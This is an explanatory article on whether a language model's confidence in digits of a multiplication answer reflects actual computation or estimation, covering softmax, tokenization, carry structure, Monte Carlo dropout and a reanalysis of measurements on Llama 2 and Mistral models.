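# Whether a language model's token probabilities show that it has computed an answer or guessed a plausible one

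## Token probabilities and what it means to compute an answer

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose someone asks a model for 592 × 392, and it gives a high probability to "2" as the first digit of the answer. The product is 232,064, so that digit is correct. The model may have multiplied the numbers, but a rough estimate between 200,000 and 300,000 would also favour "2". On other problems, a tendency to start numbers with common digits would also favour the correct first digit.

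The example comes from *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024), which found that two of Meta's Llama 2 models were confident and correct about that first digit. Arithmetic is useful for studying how far a model's confidence can be trusted, because anyone can check the answer and work out which parts of the two numbers each digit depends on. The question here is about direct answers, where the model writes the product without any working first. Direct answers are now a special case. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes current frontier models as dependent on excessive written reasoning to solve arithmetic problems.

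### From text to a probability

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a prefix, the text so far. In its example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the program picks one continuation, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The model answers questions in the same way, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question.

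Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that position. Both add their results to the vector already there. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. When the prompt is "592 × 392 =", the hidden state at the equals sign after the last layer must contain whatever the model has computed about the first digit of the answer.

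A final matrix converts that hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "2", "1" and "3", with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also add up to 1 regardless of what the earlier layers computed. A model with no basis for an answer still has to assign probabilities, and they can be very uneven.

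Ferrando and colleagues also show that each logit is a sum to which every attention head (one of the units that do the copying) and every feed-forward block contributes directly. A logit of 4 for "2" might come from one component that has nearly computed the product, or from dozens of components that each add a small amount for different reasons. The softmax receives only the total, which is the basic reason that a token probability alone is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

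A low probability can also mislead, because some of the probability may go to tokens that have nothing to do with the number. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 puts a separate space token before a run of digits. A model of that kind might give 0.50 to a space after the equals sign, 0.45 to "2" and 0.05 to "1". The low probability of "2" would then mostly reflect uncertainty about formatting rather than about the digit. Applying the softmax to the ten digits alone removes the problem, and in this case raises "2" to 0.90. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the softmax to a chosen set of tokens in the same way, to read off a model's stated confidence in percentages. Figures from two studies may not be comparable if only one of them has done this.

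### Digits, tokens and whole answers

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers differently across model families, so a token probability may apply to one digit or to several. Llama 2 and Mistral use one token for each digit, so 232064 takes six. Qwen models do the same, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Longer numbers are then split into groups, starting from either the left or the right. GPT-4 starts from the left and cuts 1337 into 133 and 7, as *TokSuite* (2025) explains. Token counts from two Claude models, measured in September 2026 for *Watermark Claims Under Test*, fit the same pattern. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) starts from the right, so 1234567 becomes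 1, 234 and 567, and the groups line up with thousands and millions.

The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits can affect accuracy a good deal. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas every three digits from the right. The commas force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, they raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. In the paper's example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping from the left makes 830 and 352 the first tokens of the addends and 118 the first token of the answer, which covers different place values from the other two. Other separators worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas is probably not the explanation.

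Token size also determines how much of the answer a model must produce in one forward pass (one run through all its layers). *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in a single pass, whereas a model with single-digit tokens needs to produce only the 5 and can leave the other digits for later passes. A random choice among valid tokens is right one time in ten for the single digit and one time in a thousand for the whole number, so a probability of 0.3 on "578" is a far more specific prediction than 0.3 on "5". Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 stated how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without noting the difference.

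In ordinary notation, the model writes the most significant digit of the answer first. It has to produce the 2 in 232064 before it has written any of the digits to its right, although a carry from the right could change the 2.

The probability of the whole answer follows from the chain rule. With digit tokens, and with the question understood to stand before every condition,

P(232064) = P(2) × P(3 | 2) × P(2 | 23) × P(0 | 232) × P(6 | 2320) × P(4 | 23206)

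where P(3 | 2) is the probability of a 3 given that the model has already written the 2. Strictly there is a seventh factor, for ending the number at that point instead of adding another digit. Suppose the six factors were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (invented figures). Their product is about 0.013. A model can thus be 90 per cent confident of the first digit of an answer to which, as a whole, it gives a little over one chance in a hundred. Every factor after the first also depends on its prefix. P(4 | 23206) is the probability of a final 4 after five correct digits, and the model may give 4 quite a different probability after five digits of its own, some of them wrong.

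With three-digit tokens, the probability of 232064 has only two main factors, P(232) and P(064 | 232), and no single output gives the probability that the first digit is 2. For a six-digit answer, that probability is the sum of the probabilities of the hundred tokens from 200 to 299.

The top probability leaves out how the rest is spread. Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

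The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 3.32 bits when ten digits share it equally. For the three-token example above, it is about 0.76 bits. Two distributions that both give their top digit a probability of 0.6 can have very different entropies. If a neighbouring digit holds the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, but if the nine remaining digits share it equally, the entropy is 2.24 bits. The first pattern is what one would expect from a process that has placed the answer close to a boundary, say near 300,000, without determining which side it falls on. The second looks more like a weak preference not based on a computation. Outsiders can compute these figures only roughly for commercial models. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek let users retrieve the logarithms of token probabilities, but not for all possible outputs, so an entropy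 computed from them is probably slightly too low.

### Computing, estimating and guessing

Exact computation here means a process that uses enough of the operands (the numbers being multiplied or added) to determine the answer, and is therefore right across a whole class of problems. Long multiplication is one example. An estimate also uses the operands, but it only narrows the answer to a range. For example, rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, so the estimated first digit is 2. Gambardella and colleagues think it likely that the models they tested do something like this.

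A frequency guess ignores the operands altogether and predicts from how often each digit occurs in that position. For first digits the frequencies are far from even. By Benford's law, a regularity in many real-world collections of numbers, a number begins with the digit d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is about 30 per cent for 1, 18 per cent for 2 and under 5 per cent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found digit frequencies close to this law in a large public collection of training text, and found that language models write small digits too often even on problems whose answers contain all ten digits equally.

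For 42 × 31, exact computation gives 1302, and rounding gives 40 × 30 = 1200. The frequency guess for the first digit is 1, as it is for every problem. All three processes make "1" the most probable first digit, so a correct first digit doesn't show which process produced it.

For the product 592 × 392, a guess based on how often each leading digit generally occurs would favour 1 and give 2 a probability of about 18 per cent. A model that puts most of its probability on 2, the correct first digit, has therefore used more than those frequencies. But rounding to 600 × 400 also gives a leading 2, so this problem can't distinguish rounding from exact computation. The problem 58 × 68 can, because the product is 3944 and rounding gives 60 × 70 = 4200. A leading 3 would count against that rounding but not against estimation in general, since an estimate within one per cent of the true product would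 also begin with 3. More accurate estimates get more leading digits right, so fewer problems can distinguish them from exact computation.

Recall is one case that falls between the definitions. A model that has seen "7 × 8 = 56" thousands of times may reproduce the 56 from memory. This uses both operands in full and gives the right answer, but that memory alone would not help with 7 × 9. A model that has memorized every product of two single digits, however, would be right on all such problems, and a person doing long multiplication relies on the same kind of memory at each step. Recall becomes a less plausible explanation as the operands grow, because there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 810,000 of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of five-digit numbers.

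Partial rules are harder to classify as computation or guessing. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how several models complete short problems such as 226 − 68. It describes the process as a "bag of heuristics", in which many internal units each respond to a simple pattern in the operands and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, which alone gives only an estimate. A hypothetical second rule that the result must end in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and another rule about size would leave 158. Together, the rules would identify the right answer even though none of them performs subtraction. With fewer rules, or on a problem where two of them conflict, the same process produces a plausible number in roughly the right range.

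Researchers disagree about whether the mechanism is this loose. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating the helices of the two addends, which is much closer to a proper algorithm. On either account, whether a model computed or guessed is a matter of degree. A process can be judged by how much of each operand it uses, how narrowly it confines the answer, and how wide a class of problems it gets right, and it may do well on one of these and badly on another.

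### Right, calibrated, computed

People who ask whether a model "really knows" an answer often confuse three questions. The first is whether the answer is right, which a calculator can check for arithmetic. The second is whether the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent are right. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, and the studies that measure it cover much more than arithmetic. The third is which process produced the answer.

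Calibration does not show whether a model has computed an answer. A model could ignore the operands and always give the first digit the probabilities in Benford's law, such as 0.30 for "1" and 0.18 for "2". If the true answers follow that law, the model is perfectly calibrated on first digits even though it has computed nothing. Another model could carry out long multiplication correctly but have a last layer that flattens the logits, so that the correct digit is always the most probable but never gets more than 0.4. That model is badly underconfident, because picking its top digit always gives the right answer. Someone who saw only the probabilities, 0.30 from the first model and 0.40 from the second, would have little reason to suspect that the two work differently.

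## How much of the calculation each digit of a product requires

The evidence that a high probability on a digit can provide depends on how much of the multiplication that digit requires. This amount varies widely within a single product and can be worked out by hand, without a model. The arithmetic below is original except where credited to a named paper, and most of it can be checked with a calculator.

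### Columns and carries

In 47 × 68 = 3196, the final 6 depends only on the last digit of each number, while the 9 beside it depends on all four digits. Long multiplication works through the columns from the right. The units column is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives the 6 and carries 5. The tens column is 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 74, and adding the 5 makes 79, which gives the 9 and carries 7. The hundreds column is 4 × 6 = 24, and adding the 7 makes 31, which gives the first two digits of the product.

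Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the general rule with the digits numbered from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Column k contains the sum

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, taken over all pairs with i + j = k

and the digit cₖ and the outgoing carry rₖ follow from that sum and the incoming carry:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

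Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 592 × 392 the rule gives:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 72 | 10 | 82 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | 5×3 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 3 |
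| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Forgetting the carry of 3 into the hundreds column would put a 7 there instead of a 0. Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in adding two numbers, where they never exceed 1. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports carries of up to 30 in its data on products of two four-digit numbers, where the largest possible carry is 35. In such a product, the fullest column adds four products of single digits, and the units column contains only one. The leftmost of the eight digits is just the last carry.

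The first digit of 232,064 comes at the end of a chain of carries that runs through every other column. Bai and colleagues point out that cₖ depends on every digit product with i + j ≤ k, but that a product's effect shrinks as i + j gets smaller, because each carry divides by ten. Some operand digits can therefore affect a digit of the answer but almost never do.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses average sensitivity to measure how much of the calculation each bit of a binary product requires. A product bit's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to the operands that would flip it, averaged over all operands. For two N-bit numbers, the average sensitivity of the bit at position k is roughly the smaller of k and 2N − k. It is low at both ends of the product and highest in the middle, where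 an average of about half of the 2N possible single-bit changes would flip the product bit.

The same kind of count works for 592 × 392 in decimal. There are 52 ways to change a single digit in either operand without creating a leading zero. The table shows how many of these change the product's first digit, the 0 in its hundreds place, and its last digit.

| Operand digits changed | Possible changes | Change the first digit | Change the hundreds digit | Change the last digit |
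|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 16 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| Tens | 18 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Units | 18 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The first digit of a product depends mostly on the leading digits of the operands, and the last digit depends only on their units digits, but almost any change to the operands changes the middle digits. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) divides up two-digit products in much the same way. A transformer might still be able to compute the middle digits directly. Amiri and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with unlimited numerical precision can express multiplication. They also prove that an idealised transformer, in which each attention head looks at a single position, must write a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to N before it can produce the middle bit.

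### The first digit

In the worst case, finding the first digit of a product requires the whole calculation. Gambardella and colleagues give the example of 31622776601683793319, whose square begins with 9, and the next whole number, whose square begins with 1. The square root of 10³⁹ lies between the two numbers, so the first square is just below 10³⁹ and the second is just above it. The numbers share their first eighteen digits, so a process that used only those digits could not get the first digit of both squares right.

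Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for addition in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. An algorithm that writes the most significant digit of a sum first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start, whereas one that starts with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. The proof concerns algorithms that are always right, so a digit is necessary even if it affects the leading digit of the sum in only one case. Such cases can be rare. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), when several three-digit numbers are added, the units digit of one of them can decide whether the total reaches 1,000 only if everything else adds up to between 991 and 999.

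Most of the information in the operands of 592 × 392 is irrelevant to the first digit of the product. If the last digit of each operand is unknown, the product lies between 590 × 390 = 230,100 and 599 × 399 = 239,001. All hundred possible products begin with 23, so the first two digits of each operand determine the first two digits of the answer.

Gambardella and colleagues write that the only way to discover the leading 2 is to compute the multiplication. They are right about the general problem, but for this product it is enough to round the operands to 600 and 400, as they themselves suggest the models do.

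The first digit of each operand would not have been enough to determine the first digit of the product here. Products of the form 5xx × 3xx run from 150,000 to 239,001, and only about a third of them reach 200,000, so a process that used only the 5 and the 3 should favour a leading 1. Of the 81 possible pairs of leading digits for three-digit operands, only six determine the first digit of the product (2 with 5, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5, in either order). The first two digits of each operand determine it for roughly four fifths of all pairs of operands.

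### An estimate with a 5 per cent error

If an estimator's relative error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent, its estimates of 592 × 392 scatter around the exact product, 232,064, with a standard deviation of 11,603. We can define the probability of a digit in a given position as the share of possible estimates that have that digit in that position.

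An estimate begins with 2 if it falls between 200,000 and 300,000, a range that extends 2.76 standard deviations below the true product and 5.85 above it. A normally distributed estimate falls in that range with probability 0.997, so the correct first digit gets that probability. For the second digit to be right as well, the estimate must fall between 230,000 and 240,000, a range that extends only 0.18 standard deviations below the true product and 0.68 above it. The probability of that is 0.32. Given the correct "23", the correct third digit gets a probability of about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a random guess.

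This estimator gives the correct first digit a probability close to 1 without doing any long multiplication. It does much worse on 448 × 448 = 200,704. The standard deviation of its estimate is 10,035, and the true product is only 704, or 0.07 standard deviations, above the boundary at 200,000. The correct first digit, 2, gets a probability of 0.53, and nearly all the rest goes to the digit 1. The table also includes 447 × 447, whose product is just below the same boundary, and an estimator with a 1 per cent error.

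| Product | Correct digit | Probability with 5 per cent error | Probability with 1 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 592 × 392 = 232,064 | First, 2 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |
| 592 × 392 = 232,064 | Second, 3 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 448 × 448 = 200,704 | First, 2 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 447 × 447 = 199,809 | First, 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The estimator's confidence therefore depends on how far the product is from the nearest digit boundary, relative to the size of the estimator's error. Long multiplication takes the same number of steps for 448 × 448 as for 592 × 392, so the amount of work does not explain the difference in confidence.

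The distance also depends on the digit. Six-digit numbers that begin with 1 span a factor of two, from 100,000 to 200,000, so a 5 per cent error does not change the first digit of a product near the middle of that range. Numbers that begin with 9 span only about 11 per cent, so even in the middle of their range the estimator cannot give the 9 a probability above about 0.71.

When both operands are drawn uniformly from all numbers of the chosen length, the 5 per cent estimator gives the correct first digit an average probability of about 0.84. That is roughly the average confidence that Gambardella and colleagues measured for Llama 2. The calculation favours the estimator by centring its estimates on the true product, which a real process does not know. An estimator that spread its probability around its own slightly mistaken estimate would average about 0.77. In both cases, high average confidence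 in first digits requires only a rough estimate of the product.

A model might begin an exact computation with an estimate and then refine it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports signs that a model represents the approximate size of a product in earlier layers than its exact value.

### Testing near a boundary

The pair 447 × 447 and 448 × 448 distinguishes exact computation from estimation much better than 592 × 392 does, because the correct first digit is 1 for the smaller product and 2 for the larger. Exact computation would make the correct digit the most probable in each case. With the 5 per cent estimator, the probability of 2 rises only from 0.49 to 0.53.

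Confidence on one such problem would still be weak evidence of exact computation, because a model can be confident in a wrong estimate. A process that rounds each operand to the nearest ten turns both problems into 450 × 450 = 202,500. It could then give 2 a probability of 0.99 as the first digit in both cases, which would be right for 448 × 448 and wrong for its neighbour. Accuracy on both sides of many boundaries distinguishes exact computation from estimation. An estimator's accuracy should fall towards 50% as the products approach a boundary, and the distance at which it starts to fall indicates the size of the estimator's error.

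Randomly chosen problems rarely require a precise calculation to get the first digit. Only about 8 per cent of products of uniformly drawn operands lie within 1 per cent of a first-digit boundary, so ten random problems contain fewer than one such product on average. An experimenter therefore has to pick problems near a boundary deliberately, preferably not squares, which a model may have seen more often in training. For example, 512 × 392 is 200,704 and 511 × 391 is 199,801, so the two products fall on either side of 200,000.

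Passing the test limits how large the model's error can be but doesn't prove that it is zero. The products 199,809 and 200,704 differ from 200,000 by 0.10 and 0.35 per cent. A model that reliably got such pairs right could not be relying on an estimate accurate only to within 5 per cent, but it could be relying on one accurate to within 0.01 per cent. That estimate would fail on pairs whose products are closer together, and the squares of the two 20-digit numbers are an extreme example of such a pair.

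### The last digit

The rule for the last digit follows from splitting each operand into its units digit and a multiple of ten:

(10A + a₀)(10B + b₀) = 10(10AB + Ab₀ + Ba₀) + a₀b₀

The first term on the right ends in zero, so the last digit of the product is the last digit of a₀ × b₀. For 592 × 392, that digit is 4, because 2 × 2 = 4. This rule reduces the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to 100 cases, all in the multiplication table. Unlike the interval for the first digit, it has no exceptions.

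Even a very accurate estimate of a product's size gives practically no information about its last digit. The 5 per cent estimator has a standard deviation of 11,603 on this problem, while the last digit goes through all its values every ten units, so each possible last digit gets a probability of almost exactly 0.1. Improving the estimate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the standard deviation to about 23 and leave these probabilities practically unchanged.

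Half of the relevant information does not go far either. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, define the relative information gain of some inputs X about an output digit Y as

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the digit and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains, on average, once X is known. The value is 1 if the inputs fix the digit and 0 if they reveal nothing about it. Both units digits together give a value of 1 for the last digit of a product. For one units digit alone, the calculation runs through ten cases. If that digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten endings remain equally likely. An even digit other than 0 leaves five endings, a 5 leaves two, and a 0 leaves one. The remaining entropy averages 2.36 bits, against 3.03 bits at the outset, so the relative information gain is only 0.22.

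Dziri and colleagues also found that the first digit of a product correlates strongly with the first digit of each operand. They suggest that patterns in the first and last digits allow a model to guess parts of an answer without the full calculation. The operands' last digits always determine the product's last digit, but their first digits usually leave more than one possibility for its first digit.

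### Guessing from frequencies alone

A process that ignored the operands could still do better than one in ten, because the digits of products are not equally common. To find the frequencies at the front, scale each operand to a number between 1 and 10 by moving the decimal point, and do the same with the product. If both operands are uniform, the scaled product m has the probability density

g(m) = (10 ln 10 − 9 ln m) / 81

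Integrating this from d to d + 1 gives the probability that the product begins with d:

P(d) = [10 ln 10 + 9 − 9((d + 1) ln(d + 1) − d ln d)] / 81

For the last digit, it is enough to count the endings of the 100 products of two digits. Nineteen have 0 as a factor and another eight multiply 5 by a non-zero even digit, so 27 end in 0. The other endings can be counted the same way.

| Digit | First digit, uniform operands (per cent) | First digit, Benford's law (per cent) | Last digit, uniform operands (per cent) |
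|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 27 |
| 1 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 12 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 12 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4 |

The first-digit column holds only for operands drawn uniformly from all numbers of a given length. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) states that if one of two independent factors follows Benford's law, their product does too, whatever the distribution of the other factor. Problems with operands taken from real documents might therefore have a baseline closer to the law. Narrow ranges can shift the frequencies far in either direction, so a study that draws its operands from an unusual range needs its own baseline. In a simulation in *Arithmetical Tugs of War and Benford's Law* (2014), one factor ranged from 5 to 11 and the other from 8 to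 31, and 52.7 per cent of the products began with 1.

If a guesser assigns each digit a probability equal to its true frequency, the average probability it gives the correct digit is the sum of the squared frequencies. For uniform operands, this is 0.149 for the first digit of the product and 0.145 for the last. These values are nearly equal, so digit frequencies alone would not explain a model being more confident about the first digit than the last.

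A guesser can raise its average by putting all its probability on the most common digit, although it is then no longer calibrated. Always answering 1 for the first digit averages 0.24, and always answering 0 for the last averages 0.27. No process that ignores the operands can average higher over many such problems.

The limit for the last digit also applies to a process that uses only one of the two units digits. When that digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the process can give the correct last digit a probability of at most 0.1 on average. The limit is 0.2 for a non-zero even digit, 0.5 for a 5 and 1 for a 0, and the average over the ten digits is again 0.27. If a model has been given none of the answer's digits and still averages clearly more than 0.27 on the correct last digit, it must be using the units digits of both operands on at least some of the problems.

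## Measured confidence on the first and last digits of a product

Gambardella and colleagues at the University of Tokyo measured confidence on the first and last digits of a product in Meta's Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, all released in 2023. "7B" and "13B" mean 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All three models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the results are evidence about models of that generation.

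Every prompt contained two correctly solved multiplications followed by the problem, and the model had to write the product without intermediate steps. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the examples were 111 × 472 = 52,392 and 362 × 194 = 70,228. Neither of those answers begins with 2 or ends with 4, so a model that copied its first and last digits from the examples would have got both wrong. A wider test used operands of two to five digits, with ten problems for each of the 16 combinations of lengths and random examples whose operands had the same lengths as the problem's. All three models write one digit per token.

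### Monte Carlo dropout

The confidence figures in the study come from Monte Carlo dropout, a method Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, not from token probabilities.

Ordinary dropout is a training technique. In every forward pass, the training program sets a random proportion of the neurons' outputs to zero, and the network has to make its prediction with the rest. As *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, this amounts to training many different but overlapping networks. Dropout is normally off once training is over, so the same prompt always produces the same probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The procedure in the study had four steps:

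1. Run the prompt through the network with a dropout rate of 0.1, so that each affected value has a one in ten chance of becoming zero.
2. Take the token with the highest probability and ignore the probabilities themselves.
3. Repeat with new random choices until there are 100 samples.
4. Take the share of samples that have the correct digit as the confidence in that digit.

This share can be far from the token probability. Suppose that only 2 and 1 are serious candidates for the first digit, and that the logit of 2 is higher by 0.2. The softmax then gives 2 a probability of 0.55. If dropout randomly changes the gap between the logits with a standard deviation of 0.1, 2 still ranks first in about 98 per cent of runs. With a standard deviation of 1, it ranks first in only 58 per cent. The share can also be lower than the token probability. A gap of 2 gives the leading digit a token probability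 of 0.88, but with a standard deviation of 4, that digit ranks first in only 69 per cent of runs. Monte Carlo confidence therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation that dropout causes.

Counting the top tokens is also not the usual way to apply Monte Carlo dropout. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method as estimating uncertainty from the variance of the outputs across runs. A count treats a run in which 2 is only slightly more probable than 1 the same as a run in which 2 has nearly all the probability.

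The method is attractive because it has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and the distribution reflects how tightly the training data determine them. Gal and Ghahramani showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian one. Each random pattern of zeros is then like a sample from the networks that are plausible given the training data, and agreement among the samples means that the data support the answer. This interpretation holds only if dropout is used during training as well as afterwards.

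### Did training include dropout?

Gambardella and colleagues say in an appendix that they do not know how Meta and Mistral AI trained these models. They infer that the training included dropout because the models still write reasonable text with a tenth of the values missing, and they think only training with dropout makes a model this robust. Google's Gemma, which they also tried, produced nonsense under the same treatment and did not answer with numbers.

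The evidence suggests that Llama 2 was trained without dropout. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), lists the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and gradient clipping, but not dropout. This omission is weak evidence by itself, but Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) state in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* that the Llama family has no dropout layers and that the Bayesian argument therefore does not extend naturally to it. Developers also have a good reason to omit dropout. It is meant to stop a network from memorizing data that it sees repeatedly, and large language models typically see their data about once. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the models without it did better.

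We can only infer from general practice whether Mistral-7B used dropout. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) describes dropout as largely abandoned in large language models, although *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) notes that some recent models still use it.

Robustness to dropout is poor evidence about how a model was trained. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues switched on dropout only after training, at a rate of 1 per cent in the upper feed-forward layers, and accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent. They count this as a significant loss, but the answers were far from nonsense. Their dropout rate was much lower than the 10 per cent in the arithmetic study, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) found that 53 per cent of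 the models it tested lost a great deal of accuracy under Monte Carlo dropout, and that robustness depended on architecture, so Gemma may have failed because of its architecture rather than its training.

Llama 2 very probably never trained with dropout. If so, the Bayesian interpretation fails for it, but the figures still measure how often the model's top choice stays the same when dropout randomly disables parts of the network. This seems to be somewhat related to whether the answer is right. When Liu, Pourreza and colleagues added random noise to the upper layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, its answers to school mathematics questions varied more on questions it got wrong. But across questions, this variation had a correlation of only 0.58 with the variation from ordinary random token sampling, so a Monte Carlo confidence of 0.87 should not be read as a token probability of 0.87.

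### Results in free generation

Both Llama models were confident of the correct first digit of 592 × 392, but each wrote the correct sixth digit, 4, in only about 20 per cent of samples. The models were generating freely, so the sixth digit followed five digits they had already written, right or wrong.

The same contrast appears in the wider test. The table gives the average confidence in the correct digit for operands of equal length. The bottom row is the mean over all 16 combinations of lengths, calculated from the study's figures.

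| Digits in each operand | First digit, Llama 2-7B | First digit, Llama 2-13B | First digit, Mistral-7B | Last digit, Llama 2-7B | Last digit, Llama 2-13B | Last digit, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
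| All combinations | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The first-digit figures cannot come from digit frequencies. A process that ignores the operands can average at most 0.24 on the first digit, and the lowest of the study's 48 first-digit averages is 0.71. The models must also have used more than the leading digit of each operand, because a process that always made the best possible guess from those two digits alone would average about 0.70 for long operands drawn uniformly.

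For the last digit, a process that doesn't use the units digits of both operands can't average a probability above 0.27 on the correct answer over many problems. All three models are well above that limit on products of two-digit numbers, so they must have used both units digits at least some of the time. On products of five-digit numbers, all three are below it. Llama's 0.11 and 0.13 are no better than the 0.145 of a guesser that gives each digit its true frequency. The second decimal place is unreliable with only ten problems, but these two figures give no evidence that the model multiplied the units digits.

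Gambardella and colleagues also give standard deviations for Mistral, whose confidence in the last digit of five-digit products has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If 0.07 is the spread across the ten problems, the low mean does not come from averaging a few solved problems with many unsolved ones, because a single confidence of 0.9 would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.2.

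Confidence in the last digit falls steeply as the operands get longer, although that digit always depends only on the product of the two units digits. The drop must therefore come from something other than that multiplication. With longer operands, the model has to find the units digits among more tokens, keep count of more digits in its answer, and continue from more of its own earlier digits, which may be wrong.

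Operand order also seems to affect last-digit confidence. Confidence was higher when the longer operand came first in 15 of 18 comparisons, which cover six pairs of unequal lengths in three models. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so a model that reliably picked out the units digits and multiplied them would show no such difference.

### The rounding hypothesis

Gambardella and colleagues claim both that finding the first digit of the product requires the full multiplication and that the models round to 600 × 400. The second claim fits typical problems better, so the models' confidence in the first digit on such problems does not show that they can multiply.

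The study's figures suggest that the models estimate the first digit rather than work it out by long multiplication. Multiplying two two-digit numbers involves four products of single digits, and multiplying two five-digit numbers involves 25. If a model carried out all of these imperfectly, its confidence in the first digit should fall as the operands grow. First-digit confidence does not fall with length in any of the three models, which is what we would expect if they used only the first few digits of each operand.

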